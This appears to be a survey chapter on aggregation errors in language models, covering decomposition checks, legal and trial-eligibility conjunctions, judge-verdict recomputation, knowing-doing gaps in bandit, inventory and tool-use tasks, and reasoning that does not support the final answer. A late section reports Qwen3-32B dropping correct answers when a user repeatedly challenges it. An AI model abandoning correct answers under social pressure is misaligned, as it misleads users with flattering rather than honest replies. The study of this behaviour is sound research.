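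If a model's direct answer disagrees with the one it reaches through sub-questions, a user might trust the second. Madhwal and colleagues tested whether this helps, using nine models and 1,433 questions from six datasets. The models had no documents to consult, and the researchers checked every set of sub-questions by hand. The models answered each question directly, then with the full list of sub-questions in one prompt, and then one sub-question at a time.

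The list helped some models much more than others. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 46% to 72% on Bamboogle, while GPT-5.1 rose only from 85% to 88%. On MuSiQue, GPT-5.1 scored about 54% with or without the list, and 46% when it answered the sub-questions separately. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models have already learned to decompose questions themselves. GPT-5.1 had its built-in reasoning on, so it could work through the steps even on the direct question. The prompts with the list also included solved examples that the direct prompts lacked, which may account for part of the smaller models' gains.

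Decomposition can't supply a fact that the model doesn't have. When GPT-5.1's direct and decomposed answers disagreed, both were wrong in 67% of cases. Only the decomposed answer was right in 15%, and only the direct answer in 18%, so switching to the decomposed answer would have slightly lowered the model's accuracy.

Madhwal and colleagues instead had the model reply "I don't know" whenever the two answers disagreed. On the 123 Bamboogle questions, GPT-5.1 got 19 wrong when asked directly. The two answers disagreed on 14 questions, and the direct answer was wrong in 12 of them. Withholding those 14 would leave 109 answers, 102 of them right, and raise accuracy among the answers given from 85% to 94%. It would also withhold two correct answers, and the method requires preparing a decomposition and making at least one extra call per question.

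Repeating the direct question caught far fewer errors than comparing the direct answer with the step-by-step one. With seven samples per question, withholding any answer without a majority caught 18% of GPT-5.1's errors on Bamboogle, while checking for disagreement between the two routes caught 63%. On MuSiQue, the figures were 5% and 59%. The model often repeated the same wrong answer when asked the same question again, but gave a different one when it had to go through the steps.

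A shaky fact, a bad shortcut or a failure to put two facts together can all make the answers differ. Each is a reason for doubt, so disagreement is useful here, but it is hard to interpret as a measure of how well the model combines facts. The method also misses errors when the model gives the same wrong answer both ways. GPT-5.1 often did this on CRAG, a set of factual questions, where asking the model "Are you sure?" worked better, with an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.67 for disagreement. Withholding an answer when either check gave reason for doubt increased the AUROC to 0.81.

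## Legal exams, trial eligibility and compliance checks, where every condition must hold

Many legal questions are conjunctions, like the one about the aunt's lunch: every condition must hold. Suppose a couple sue a baker because no cake arrived on their wedding day. In simplified form, the law makes the baker liable if two conditions hold:

liable = contract AND breach

If the couple never replied to the baker's quote, there was no contract. If they ordered the cake but gave the wrong date, there was a contract but no breach. Either way, the baker isn't liable.

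When every condition must hold, a correct "no" is weak evidence that the sub-answers are correct, because a model can overlook two of three failed conditions and still reach the right verdict. If all the conditions are met, a single mistaken "not met" is enough to make the verdict wrong.

### German exam answers

German law students learn to write out this reasoning in four steps. They name the legal rule that might apply, define its conditions, check the facts against those conditions and state the result. The third step, which German lawyers call *Subsumtion*, applies the rule to the facts.

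Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, gave 12 models 596 exam cases and 531 short yes/no questions. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, compared each answer with an expert's solution. For the exam cases, it awarded up to 20 points for the result, 15 for the application and 65 for eight other qualities. For the short questions, it awarded up to 40 for the result, 25 for the application, 25 for legal knowledge and 10 for clarity. The separate scores allowed the researchers to count answers in which the application and the outcome didn't match:

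| | Answers | Sound application, wrong outcome | Weak application, right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 new exam cases | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| 581 published exam cases | 6,959 | 16 (0.2%) | 18 (0.3%) |
| 531 short questions | 6,365 | 222 (3.5%) | 175 (2.7%) |

Such mismatches are rare, even among the errors. The models gave the wrong decision in 1,541 answers to the short questions, and only 222 of those (14%) had a sound application. At most 4,649 of the correct decisions also had one, so when the application was sound, the decision was wrong at least 4.6% of the time (222 of 4,871). The corresponding rate on the household problems in AgentCoMa was over 40%, but there the models answered the parts in separate conversations. Here the application and the decision come from the same answer, so the rate is closer to a direct count of aggregation errors.

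The four strongest commercial models had these mismatches in 4.4% of short answers, compared with 2.8% for the six open-weight models. They also made fewer wrong decisions overall, so about 23% of their wrong decisions came with a sound application, compared with 10% for the open-weight models. Larger models showed a similar pattern on AgentCoMa.

The answer format may have caused some of the 222 mismatches. The prompt for the short questions asked for "yes" or "no" first and the reasoning second. Unless a model had reasoned privately beforehand, it gave its verdict before working through the law. In the exam cases, where the result comes after the reasoning, there were almost no mismatches. The two kinds of question also had different marking schemes, so this comparison doesn't prove that the order was responsible.

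The judge may also have missed some mismatches. It scored the application and the result in the same reply, with the correct answer in view, so a wrong result may have lowered the application score. For exam cases, its instructions listed contradictory results as a reason for a low application score. The instruction not to penalize one error twice could instead add false mismatches, because an answer could earn a good application score even though its wrong result followed from an early mistake. Human graders checked the judge on 45 exam solutions, 15 of them by models, but on none of the short answers.

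Most of the failures that Nagl and colleagues flagged in the published exam cases happened before the last step. In 541 answers, the models argued from the wrong legal rules, and in 992 they wrote at length but analysed the main problems poorly. Open-weight models chose the wrong rules in 11% of their answers, compared with 3.3% for the strongest commercial models.

### Conditions within conditions

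In real disputes, a condition that must hold often has its own set of conditions that must all hold. Suppose someone dies and the beneficiaries of an accident policy sue the insurer. The insurer must pay if the death was an accident under the contract, which requires it to have been sudden, fortuitous and external. Whether it was external depends on whether the person choked, for instance, or died of an existing illness.

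Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, turned 24,406 Korean court judgments into trees of such issues, with the court's conclusion on each. They tested 12 models on 300 of these cases. Each model read the facts and the claim, then predicted the court's order. An LLM judge went through the tree and checked whether the model had raised each issue and decided it as the court did. The score is

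score = 5F + 2c/N + 3r/N

where F is 1 if the model predicted the right order and 0 otherwise, N is the number of issues below the main claim, c is how many the model raised, and r is how many it both raised and decided correctly. A model that raises three of four issues, decides two correctly and predicts the right order scores 5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 8.

We need the separate component scores to detect an aggregation error, because different failures can produce the same total. A model that decides every issue correctly but predicts the wrong order scores 5, and so does a model that guesses the right order without raising any issues.

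The best model, GPT-4.1, averaged 5.71 out of 10. Lee and colleagues illustrate two kinds of error with the insurance case. EXAONE 3.5, a Korean model, made a decomposition error by never splitting the question of whether the death was an accident into smaller issues. OpenAI's o3 raised the right issue, but a paramedic's report misled it into concluding that the person had choked. Better aggregation would not have helped o3, because its sub-answer was wrong.

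Two groups of lawyers agreed closely when they applied these rubrics (0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), while the stronger LLM judges agreed with the lawyers less closely (0.62 to 0.74). Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did the main scoring, tended to give credit for issues that the lawyers considered missing or wrong. This can make a wrong order look like an aggregation error when the model in fact got an issue wrong.

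A newer test also suggests that choosing the law is harder for models than drawing the conclusion. In *LEGALSCOPE*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 28 models and model variants argue an assigned side of issues from real Chinese cases. The models averaged 72.6 out of 100 for whether the conclusion followed from the cited law and facts, but 66.9 for whether the cited law was relevant. The automatic scores for individual answers correlated only weakly with two lawyers' scores (0.31), although the lawyers also gave lower marks for relevance.

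### Who can join a clinical trial

A clinical trial has inclusion criteria, which a patient must meet, and exclusion criteria, which the patient must not meet. With inclusion criteria I₁ to Iₘ and exclusion criteria E₁ to Eₙ, the rule is

eligible = I₁ AND … AND Iₘ AND (not E₁) AND … AND (not Eₙ)

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* describes a 10-year-old boy who snores, sometimes stops breathing at night and falls asleep in class. GPT-4.1 was asked in a single prompt whether he was eligible for a trial recruiting people with these symptoms of sleep apnoea. It found that he had the right symptoms and found no exclusion criterion that he met, although his record had no information on several. It still ruled him ineligible because the trial wasn't explicitly open to children. The criteria set no age limit, so the verdict relied on a condition that wasn't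 among them.

To see how often stated reasons really determine the verdict, *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) reports the following test:

1. A model rules a patient ineligible and gives its reasons.
2. A second model edits the patient's record as little as possible so that those reasons no longer apply.
3. A third model discards edits that fail to remove the reasons, create new obstacles or make no medical sense.
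4. The original model judges the edited record.

If the reasons were complete and the verdict depended on them, the verdict should now be "eligible". It changed in only 27% to 65% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. A clinician judged about 80% of a sample of the edits valid, so faulty edits may explain some of the unchanged verdicts.

Incomplete reasons may explain other cases. A model can correctly justify a "no" by naming only one of three obstacles. If that obstacle is removed, the patient is still ineligible, and the model is right to keep its verdict. Asking GPT-4.1 to list every change the patient would need raised the rate from 49% to 58%, so incomplete reasons probably account for part of the problem. The test measures whether the verdict depends on the stated reasons, which is a stricter requirement than consistency between the two.

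Another experiment in the same study comes closer to isolating the last step. Patient records rarely cover every criterion, so the researchers wrote rules for filling the gaps. They then gave GPT-5 more and more help and measured how often its verdict was the one that the rules required. One version of the prompt asked for an overall decision, and the other asked for a judgement on each criterion first:

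| What GPT-5 received | Overall decision | Each criterion first |
|---|---|---|
| Patient record and trial criteria | 70.2% | 62.8% |
| The same, plus the rules for gaps | 67.9% | 66.3% |
| The same, plus what the record shows on each condition | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| The same, plus a value for each gap | 71.4% | 81.1% |

In the last row, GPT-5 had a value for every condition that the record or the rules could settle, and mainly had to combine them. It still gave a different verdict from the one required in 19% to 29% of cases. Some of these verdicts may reflect a different assumption about how a doctor should treat missing information, but under the prompt's rules they are aggregation errors. The rate is much higher than on the German exams, perhaps because a trial can have a dozen criteria, many with missing information.

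### Handing the last step to a program

The same study introduces VERDICT, a system in which the language model translates the trial's criteria and the patient's record into logical formulas. A solver then combines them, instead of the language model, to decide whether the patient is eligible. The solver is a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. It also finds the smallest set of facts that would have to change to reverse the decision. Changing those facts in the formulas always reverses the decision, because the solver derives both the decision and the set of facts from the same formulas.

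If neither the record nor the rules supply a value, the solver looks for any value that would make the patient eligible. "Eligible" therefore means that no known fact rules the patient out. On its own, that verdict could be overcommitment, but the system lists its assumptions so that a clinician can check them.

On 552 pairs of patients and trials, VERDICT, which uses a solver, was 90.2% accurate with GPT-4.1, compared with 87.9% for the best approach without one. With the weaker GPT-4o mini, the lead was larger, at 76.6% against 69.9%. A panel of five GPT-5 judges labeled these pairs, and a clinician checked only a sample of the labels. Using a solver doesn't guarantee good results. On a second set of 363 pairs, with GPT-5-mini, another solver-based system was 73% accurate, compared with 84% for VERDICT.

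The researchers traced all 59 of VERDICT's errors on that second set. In 31 cases, the system had filled a gap in the record differently from the benchmark. In 14, the benchmark's labels were looser than strict eligibility, and in 10 the language model had mistranslated the text. The other four involved criteria that a record can't settle or an incomplete trial description. The solver removed errors in combining the criteria, but deciding what to assume about missing facts was harder.

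### Recomputing a judge's verdict from its findings

A simpler version of this remedy needs no solver. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to grade customer-service agents, models that talk to customers and act through software tools. Its 120 tasks come from banking, insurance and four other regulated fields. In one task, a cash machine pays out $60 but debits the customer's account by $100. If the bank wants the customer to confirm the complaint in writing, US rules require it to say so and give an address. An agent can file the dispute correctly and still omit this notice.

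A run succeeds only if the result is right and the agent followed every required step. Of 840 runs across seven models, 69% reached the right result, but only 14% also passed the check on the steps.

That check is a conjunction as well. A program tests fixed requirements, such as the order of events, and an LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, assesses matters of meaning, such as whether the agent made promises it couldn't keep. Both must pass the run. The judge returns a list of findings, each marked as passed or failed, along with an overall verdict. A short program then recomputes that verdict:

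| The judge's findings | Recomputed verdict |
|---|---|
| At least one failed | Fail |
| At least one finding, and all passed | Pass |
| No findings | The judge's original verdict stands |

The program changes the verdict to fail if the judge marks a missing notice as a minor failure but passes the run overall, and to pass if the judge fails the run even though every finding passed.

The empty list needs its own rule because "every finding passed" is logically true when there are no findings. A program that checked only for failed findings would therefore change a "fail" with no findings to a "pass" without any evidence. Keeping the original verdict avoids this, but it also lets an unsupported "pass" stand.

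The rule changed only two of the 840 verdicts, and neither change affected the results, because both runs had already failed on other grounds. It changed none when GPT-6 Astra rejudged 720 of the runs, and none in another 120 runs in which agents could submit requests themselves. A capable judge that has to list its findings against a checklist thus rarely gives a verdict that contradicts them.

The rule can't correct a wrong finding. If the judge overlooks a missing notice and marks that requirement as passed, the program turns the mistake into a "pass". The rule can also turn a correct "fail" into a "pass" if the judge leaves the reason for the failure off the list, because the remaining findings may all have passed.

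The judge was wrong far more often than it was inconsistent. An expert reviewed 120 runs and disagreed with the judge on 14. The judge passed 10 of the 93 runs that the expert failed, and failed 4 of the 27 that the expert passed. Yu and colleagues had used these runs to refine the judge, so it may do worse on new ones.

Requiring every condition to hold also magnifies the effect of false alarms. Suppose a judge makes ten findings about a flawless run and has an independent 2% chance of wrongly marking each one as failed. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and one is enough to fail the run. Making the individual findings more accurate lowers that figure, but making the judge more consistent doesn't.

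## Working out the best option and then choosing another

Some models correctly work out the value of each option and then don't choose the highest. For example, a model might correctly calculate what three savings accounts will pay and then choose one that doesn't pay the most, even though it only had to name the largest figure. The *knowing-doing gap* is the share of cases in which a model states the right analysis and then acts against it.

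Researchers often measure this gap with a *bandit task*, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". The player has a fixed number of presses to earn as much as possible from several buttons. Each button pays random amounts around an average that the player doesn't know. A greedy player keeps pressing whichever button has paid best so far, and so may miss a better one that had an unlucky start or was never tried.

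The upper confidence bound, or UCB, is a standard way to balance trying new buttons against using good ones. The player gives each button i a score and presses the one with the highest:

UCBᵢ = mᵢ + √(2 ln t / nᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the button's average payout so far, nᵢ is how often the player has pressed it, t is the total number of presses, and ln is the natural logarithm. The second term is a bonus for rarely tried buttons, and it shrinks as nᵢ grows. An untried button has an infinite score, so the player tries every button at least once.

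Suppose a player has pressed three buttons 20 times in total:

| | Presses | Average payout | Bonus | UCB score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 12 | £0.60 | 0.71 | 1.31 |
| Blue | 6 | £0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Green | 2 | £0.40 | 1.73 | 2.13 |

The next press should be green. Green has the lowest average, but two presses are too few to judge it by. If it pays only 20p, its score drops to 1.76, and after two more 20p payouts blue has the highest score.

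A model that fills in this table correctly and then presses the familiar red button has made an aggregation error. Red would be the right choice under a different rule, "press the button with the highest average", so the prompt has to specify UCB for the test to be fair.

### What Gemma 2 calculated and what it pressed

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, ran this test on Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight Google model. They told it to write down the UCB rule, calculate the scores and act on them. It played 64 bandits for 50 presses each and could write up to 2,048 tokens before each press.

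The model passed the "knowing" part if it gave its highest score to the button that actually had the highest score. The scores didn't have to be exact, because the model was bad at square roots and logarithms. For the "doing" part, a press counted as optimal if it went to the button with the highest score. It counted as greedy if it went to the highest-scoring button among those already tried, while an untried one scored higher.

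Gemma's scores pointed to the right button 87% of the time. The researchers report that, with the right scores, it made the greedy choice in 58% of cases and the optimal one in only 21%. They don't make clear whether these are shares of all presses or only of those with correct scores. Either way, the model passed over the best button more than three quarters of the time when its scores were right.

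In one published reply, the model scored blue at 1.17, green at 1.47 and every untried button at infinity. It then wrote that green had the highest score and pressed it, adding that it would explore the others later.

All the greedy errors must have been of this kind, because once a player has tried every button, pressing the one with the highest score counts as optimal. Most of the gap therefore comes from neglecting untried buttons, which is a narrower fault than a general inability to act on a calculation. In a related experiment, the researchers had the models try every button once at the start, and Gemma 2 27B then did almost as well as UCB.

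### Training on the results of its own reasoning

Schmied and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the smaller Gemma 2 models, which have 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Each model wrote its reasoning, pressed a button and received the payout as its reward, so the training strengthened reasoning that led to good payouts.

Both models then came closer to the reward they would have earned by always pressing the best button. When there were ten buttons, the 2-billion-parameter model had tried only about 40% of them before training, and training raised that by 12 percentage points. Adding an extra reward each time the model tried a new button raised it to about 70%.

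Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap, but their evidence is indirect. They measured the gap in a 27-billion-parameter model without reinforcement learning. For the trained models, they report payouts and how many buttons the models tried, but a model can try more buttons without getting better at following its own scores.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGuide*, measured the gap after training. They taught Qwen2.5 7B to answer questions about scientific papers by drafting a plan and following it, then tested it on a three-button bandit task. When the model identified the best button in its reasoning, it pressed that button 50.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the original model and the 33% expected from pressing at random.

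But the trained model's reasoning was right in only 16.5% of steps, up from 13.7%. It identified the best button and pressed it in about 8% of all steps, so for a model this small, working out the best button was a bigger obstacle than choosing it. The training combined reinforcement learning with imitation of a larger model's work, and the test can't separate their effects. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 both date from 2024, so their scores are out of date.

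### Seeing a problem and ordering the wrong stock

In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) tested newer models on a task with no simple formula. The model orders stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Hidden problems can develop in six areas: demand, the supplier, freight prices, the port, product quality and the Suez Canal. Each week the model reads a report with clues such as how long ships are waiting to unload, writes down its reasons and places an order. Shipping a unit by sea costs about $4 and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 and takes one week. Each sale lost for lack of stock costs $20.

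A high total cost could mean that the model misread the clues, or that it read them correctly and still chose bad orders. To tell these apart, Deb and Krishnan compare the model with a reference policy, a program that receives the same weekly reports. The program calculates how likely each hidden problem is, simulates about 200 possible futures and takes the action with the lowest cost across them. If the program could also see inside the port, part of the difference in cost would come from its extra information rather than from the model's bad decisions.

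At the other end of the scale is a simple rule that tops up the stock to a fixed level every week and ignores all the clues. The model's skill score is

skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of model) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference)

A model's skill score is 0 if it does no better than the simple rule and 1 if it matches the reference. In one scenario the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the simple rule, Claude saved $562 and the reference saved $2,169, so Claude's skill was 562/2,169, or 0.26.

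An LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, also read the weekly notes and recorded which problems the model had named. Deb and Krishnan then counted how often the stock ran out during real trouble, depending on whether the model had named it:

| | Problems detected | Skill | Ran out, trouble named | Ran out, trouble not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
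| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

The four models were about equally good at spotting problems, but their overall performance varied greatly. Grok and DeepSeek named problems slightly sooner than the other two, yet did worse than a rule that ignores every clue.

The third column, which Deb and Krishnan call the knowing-doing rate, is a poor measure of the gap. Stock ran out more often when a model had identified the problem, probably because severe problems are easier to notice and harder to withstand. Stock can also run out because of an order placed weeks earlier, and a model can keep its shelves full by overspending. DeepSeek correctly diagnosed a two-week canal closure, then paid for air freight and ordered 80 more units when 117 were already on their way and customers were buying about 20 a week. Its skill in that scenario was −1.45.

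Claude made the opposite mistake in the scenario that cost it $8,539. It noticed congestion at the port in week 16 and skipped its sea order. By week 22 it had no stock left, but it again ordered nothing, because 104 units were already in transit. Those units were delayed by the same congestion. The reference policy kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port had cleared.

Claude's mistake looks more like an incomplete analysis than a failure to act on a complete one. It named the problem at the port but didn't work out how that would affect the stock it was counting on. The judge counted naming the problem as "knowing", which is a low bar.

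As Deb and Krishnan disclose, the reference policy also has the advantage of using the exact probabilities that govern the simulated world, such as an 85% chance that congestion will last another week. The models get only a description in words, so some of their shortfall in skill may come from worse forecasts rather than from failing to act on good ones.

### Knowing whether a tool is needed

Models that act through software often have to decide whether they need a tool. A model asked for the capital of France and today's weather there can answer the first part from memory but needs a weather service for the second. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 1,076 tasks. They asked each model which tools a task required, without letting it carry out the task. Separately, they let it do the task and recorded which tools it used.

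Their measure of the gap is the share of tasks where the model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the share where it judged wrongly but acted correctly. On tasks that required tools throughout, the gap was 42.6 percentage points for Qwen3-235B without reasoning and 2.0 for the reasoning variant.

Because the two kinds of mismatch can cancel out in that subtraction, it helps to look only at the tasks that a model judged correctly. The table shows how often it then used the wrong tools, or used a tool when it needed none:

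| | Tools needed | No tool needed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 45% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 4% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 11% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 6% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47% | 82% |

The improvement in the first column is probably real, although the percentages for Qwen's reasoning variant are consistent with a total of 255 tasks rather than the full 310. Even if that variant had judged correctly and then acted wrongly on all of the other 55, its rate would be 22%, still half that of the variant without reasoning.

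But the second column suggests a less flattering explanation. The reasoning variant of Qwen may simply use tools more readily. That would help whenever a task needs them and hurt whenever it doesn't, without making the model any better at following its own judgement. (The 22% for the other variant is based on only 32 tasks, because it rarely recognised that it needed no tool.)

An unnecessary tool call also may not be an error. A model can correctly say that it doesn't need a translation tool and still use one to be safe. This contradicts its judgement only if the rule is to avoid tools that aren't strictly necessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning succeeded at 96% of these tasks, so the extra calls mostly added time and expense.

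### Guessing an opponent's move and ignoring the guess

In a two-player game, the best move depends on what the opponent is likely to do. Suppose each player picks A or B. If we pick A, we get 2 points when the opponent picks A and 9 when they pick B. If we pick B, we get 6 points when they pick A and 3 when they pick B. If the opponent picks A 70% of the time, picking A earns us an average of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.1 points and picking B earns us 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.1, so we should pick B.

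Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open-weight models play many such games, with the payoffs and earlier rounds in the prompt. They used simple statistical models to recover an estimate of the opponent's habits from each language model's internal numbers. Always making the best reply to that estimate would have earned more than the language model did in about 95% of games.

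The 95% figure makes the problem look worse than it is. The comparison uses the model's probabilities for A and B, so even a model with a 99% chance of making the better move earns slightly less on average than one that always makes it. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B got only 34% of the way from random to perfect play, and acting on the estimate would have closed 96% of the remaining gap. Sobotka and colleagues found the same pattern using the models' stated estimates, so it doesn't depend on reading their internal numbers.

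One cause was a preference for the letter A. The models often gave the best move a probability above 90% when it was labelled A, but a much lower probability when it was labelled B. Swapping the order of the two options didn't remove the preference. Putting the estimate into the prompt reduced it, but didn't reliably raise the models' earnings.

The models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not write out the sums. A newer commercial model, GPT-5.4 mini, had almost no gap in games with two moves, but the gap returned in games with three.

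### Whether more reasoning closes the gap

The most direct test compares one model's choices before and after it reasons. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, in a maze where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used the model's internal numbers to estimate its apparent belief about its position, and its past moves to estimate which positions it seemed to favor. The belief-action gap is the value the model lost by not making the best move according to those estimates.

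Reasoning reduced the gap from 0.467 to 0.268. The estimate of the model's position became less certain during reasoning, so greater certainty about position apparently didn't cause the improvement. However, the starting figure is not very reliable, because the preferences inferred before reasoning predicted only 29% of new moves, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

More reasoning may bring diminishing returns. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move immediately. In the median case, the move it chose stopped changing about halfway through, so the rest of the text may have had no influence on the choice. In three cases where the model walked into a wall, it correctly answered, when asked, that the way was blocked.

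On this evidence, reasoning does not always fix the problem. It probably helps most when a model would otherwise have to answer immediately, as in the maze. Gemma 2 had room to write out every score and still ignored the untried buttons, and the models in STOCKTAKE explained their orders every week. On tasks that needed tools for only some of the steps, GPT-5.5 named the right tools 71% of the time, but in four out of five of those cases it then used a different set.

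When the rule is known, a program can take over the last step, as the solver did for trial eligibility. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this for models that can write a correct algorithm but can't carry it out reliably. For UCB, one line of code that picks the largest score would have prevented every case in which Gemma had the right scores but pressed the wrong button. Ordering stock is harder to hand over to a program. The reference policy in STOCKTAKE is a program, but it needs the exact odds of every delay and shortage, which no real importer knows.

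## Written reasoning that does not support the final answer

A model's written steps can lead to one answer while its last line gives another, as when Gemma 2 scored the buttons correctly but pressed the wrong one. Suppose a model solving 3(x − 2) = 24 divides both sides by 3 to get x − 2 = 8, works out that x = 10, and then answers 8. *TrAC* (2026) uses a similar invented example to illustrate a check that adds the words "The final answer is" to the finished reasoning and has the model complete the sentence. If the model writes 10, its reasoning supported the right answer.

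Such a mismatch has two possible explanations. The model may have made an error in the last step, such as copying the wrong number. Or its answer may have been determined before it wrote the steps. For example, it might have recalled 8 from a similar exercise and given that answer despite writing out a correct solution.

### Sorting the errors in rule-finding games

In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave eight models short records of legal play from altered versions of chess, Texas Hold'em, a dice game and blackjack, and asked them to state the hidden rules. Most models found over 90% of the ordinary rules, but reasoning models did worse than non-reasoning models on the unusual ones, such as a chess piece that moves any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. On one unusual chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3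 succeeded 55–65% of the time, while the reasoning models succeeded less than 25% of the time.

To explain this, Jin and colleagues treat reasoning as a series of corrections to a guess:

new guess = old guess + γ × (α × (truth − old guess) + noise)

Here α, between −1 and 1, measures how well a sub-question targets the remaining error in the model's guess, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how far the guess moves in response. Suppose the correct answer is 20, the guess is 10, γ is 0.5 and there is no noise. A well-aimed sub-question (α = 1) moves the guess to 15, and a misleading one (α = −1) moves it to 5. Bad decomposition means a low α, bad solving means a lot of noise, and a bad summary means stopping after too few or too many steps.

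Two annotators reviewed the failures of three reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 32B, QwQ and Grok 3 Mini. Their combined results were:

| | Failures | Bad decomposition | Bad solving | Bad summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 3,659 | 4.7% | 90.5% | 4.8% |
| Texas Hold'em | 445 | 12.1% | 82.0% | 5.8% |
| Dice | 151 | 6.0% | 89.4% | 4.6% |
| Blackjack | 191 | 7.9% | 87.4% | 4.7% |

Half of the failures came from doing arithmetic on things that aren't quantities, such as card suits or chess pieces. Most of these models' wrong verdicts therefore started with a wrong sub-answer. The last column covers reasoning that stopped too early or ran on too long, whether or not the answer contradicted that reasoning, so it does not give the rate of aggregation errors.

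Jin and colleagues tried a remedy for each kind of error. They addressed bad decomposition with a template for listing the pieces or cards, proposing rules, and then checking the rules against further cases. They addressed bad solving with worked examples that avoid arithmetic, and bad summaries with a 1,000-token cap on the reasoning. The template helped most in chess and blackjack, the examples helped most in dice and Texas Hold'em, and the cap helped moderately in all four games. Using all three raised accuracy on several unusual rules in chess and dice by 20–40%, but it didn't always beat the best single remedy.

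The decomposition template was especially useful for chess, even though bad decomposition caused under 5% of the chess failures. The template also includes an instruction for the model to check its rules, so it probably prevented some solving errors too.

### Reading the reasoning without the answer

A more direct way to find mismatches is to hide the final answer and ask an assessor which answer the reasoning supports. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, did this for about 66,600 responses by six open-weight models. The questions were multiple-choice ones on subjects such as history and politics, in English, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Ukrainian and Korean. The researchers translated the reasoning into English, removed the answer and gave the rest to Llama 4 Scout, which picked an option or marked the reasoning inconclusive. The table shows how often its judgement differed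 from the model's own answer:

| | English, all answers | English, wrong answers | Korean, all answers | Korean, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.8% | 10.6% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 2.2% | 8.9% | 9.8% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 0.9% | 3.4% | 8.5% | 18.0% |

On these figures, a failed last step can explain at most about 11% of Llama 3.3's wrong answers in English, and that assumes all the mismatched reasoning pointed to the right option. A similar share of the wrong decisions on the short German law questions, 14%, came with a sound application of the law.

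Much of the mismatched reasoning probably supported no option, rather than a different option. Of the errors the assessor flagged, 24% were ambiguous facts, 23% were unsupported claims and 18% were leaps of logic, all of which can leave the reasoning too weak to support any answer. When the answer is still correct, the model may have got it from something other than the written steps.

The rates are uncertain. In a check, Llama 4 Scout chose the same answer as the human assessors for only 15 of 24 responses. Those responses may have been unusually hard, but an assessor that makes so many mistakes can't reliably measure a rate of 1% or 3%. Translation may also have damaged some of the Korean reasoning, which would make the gap between the languages look larger than it is.

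### Right reasoning and a wrong answer under pressure

Clearer cases occur when a user challenges the model's answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models a question and then challenged the answer eight times without new evidence. In one case, Qwen3-32B correctly answered a question about where tonsil tissue is found. When the user asked, "Are you sure?", the model worked through the options again and concluded that the answer was still C, but then answered D.

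On a set of 700 general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-32B abandoned a correct answer in 12% of cases with thinking on. When it first did so, its reasoning still supported the correct answer 50.7% of the time. With thinking off, it abandoned a correct answer in 30% of cases, and its reasoning still supported the correct answer in only 12.8% of those.

Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that reasoning creates the mismatch, but the contrast is smaller in counts than in shares. Per 100 questions, thinking raised the number of mismatches from about four to six and cut the number of cases where both the reasoning and the answer failed from about 26 to six. Thinking made the model more resistant to pressure overall, and mismatches make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

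These cases fit the explanation that the last step failed. In 84% of the mismatches, the model gave the correct letter the highest probability immediately after its reasoning, so the error arose later. But having the model rewrite its answer to match its reasoning did more harm than good on both multiple-choice sets. Li, Krishnan and Padman attribute this to the model also mentioning the user's wrong option in its reasoning when under pressure.

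Mismatches are also common when someone tampers with the reasoning. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted a flawed argument at the start of the thinking of 12 open-weight reasoning models. To pass, a model had to take the same position in its reasoning and its answer, or explain any change, and the inserted argument had to affect either the reasoning or the answer. The models failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly because of inconsistencies after the insertion, which were comparatively rare in untouched responses. A model that notices the flaw and corrects it without comment also fails this test, even though its answer is right.

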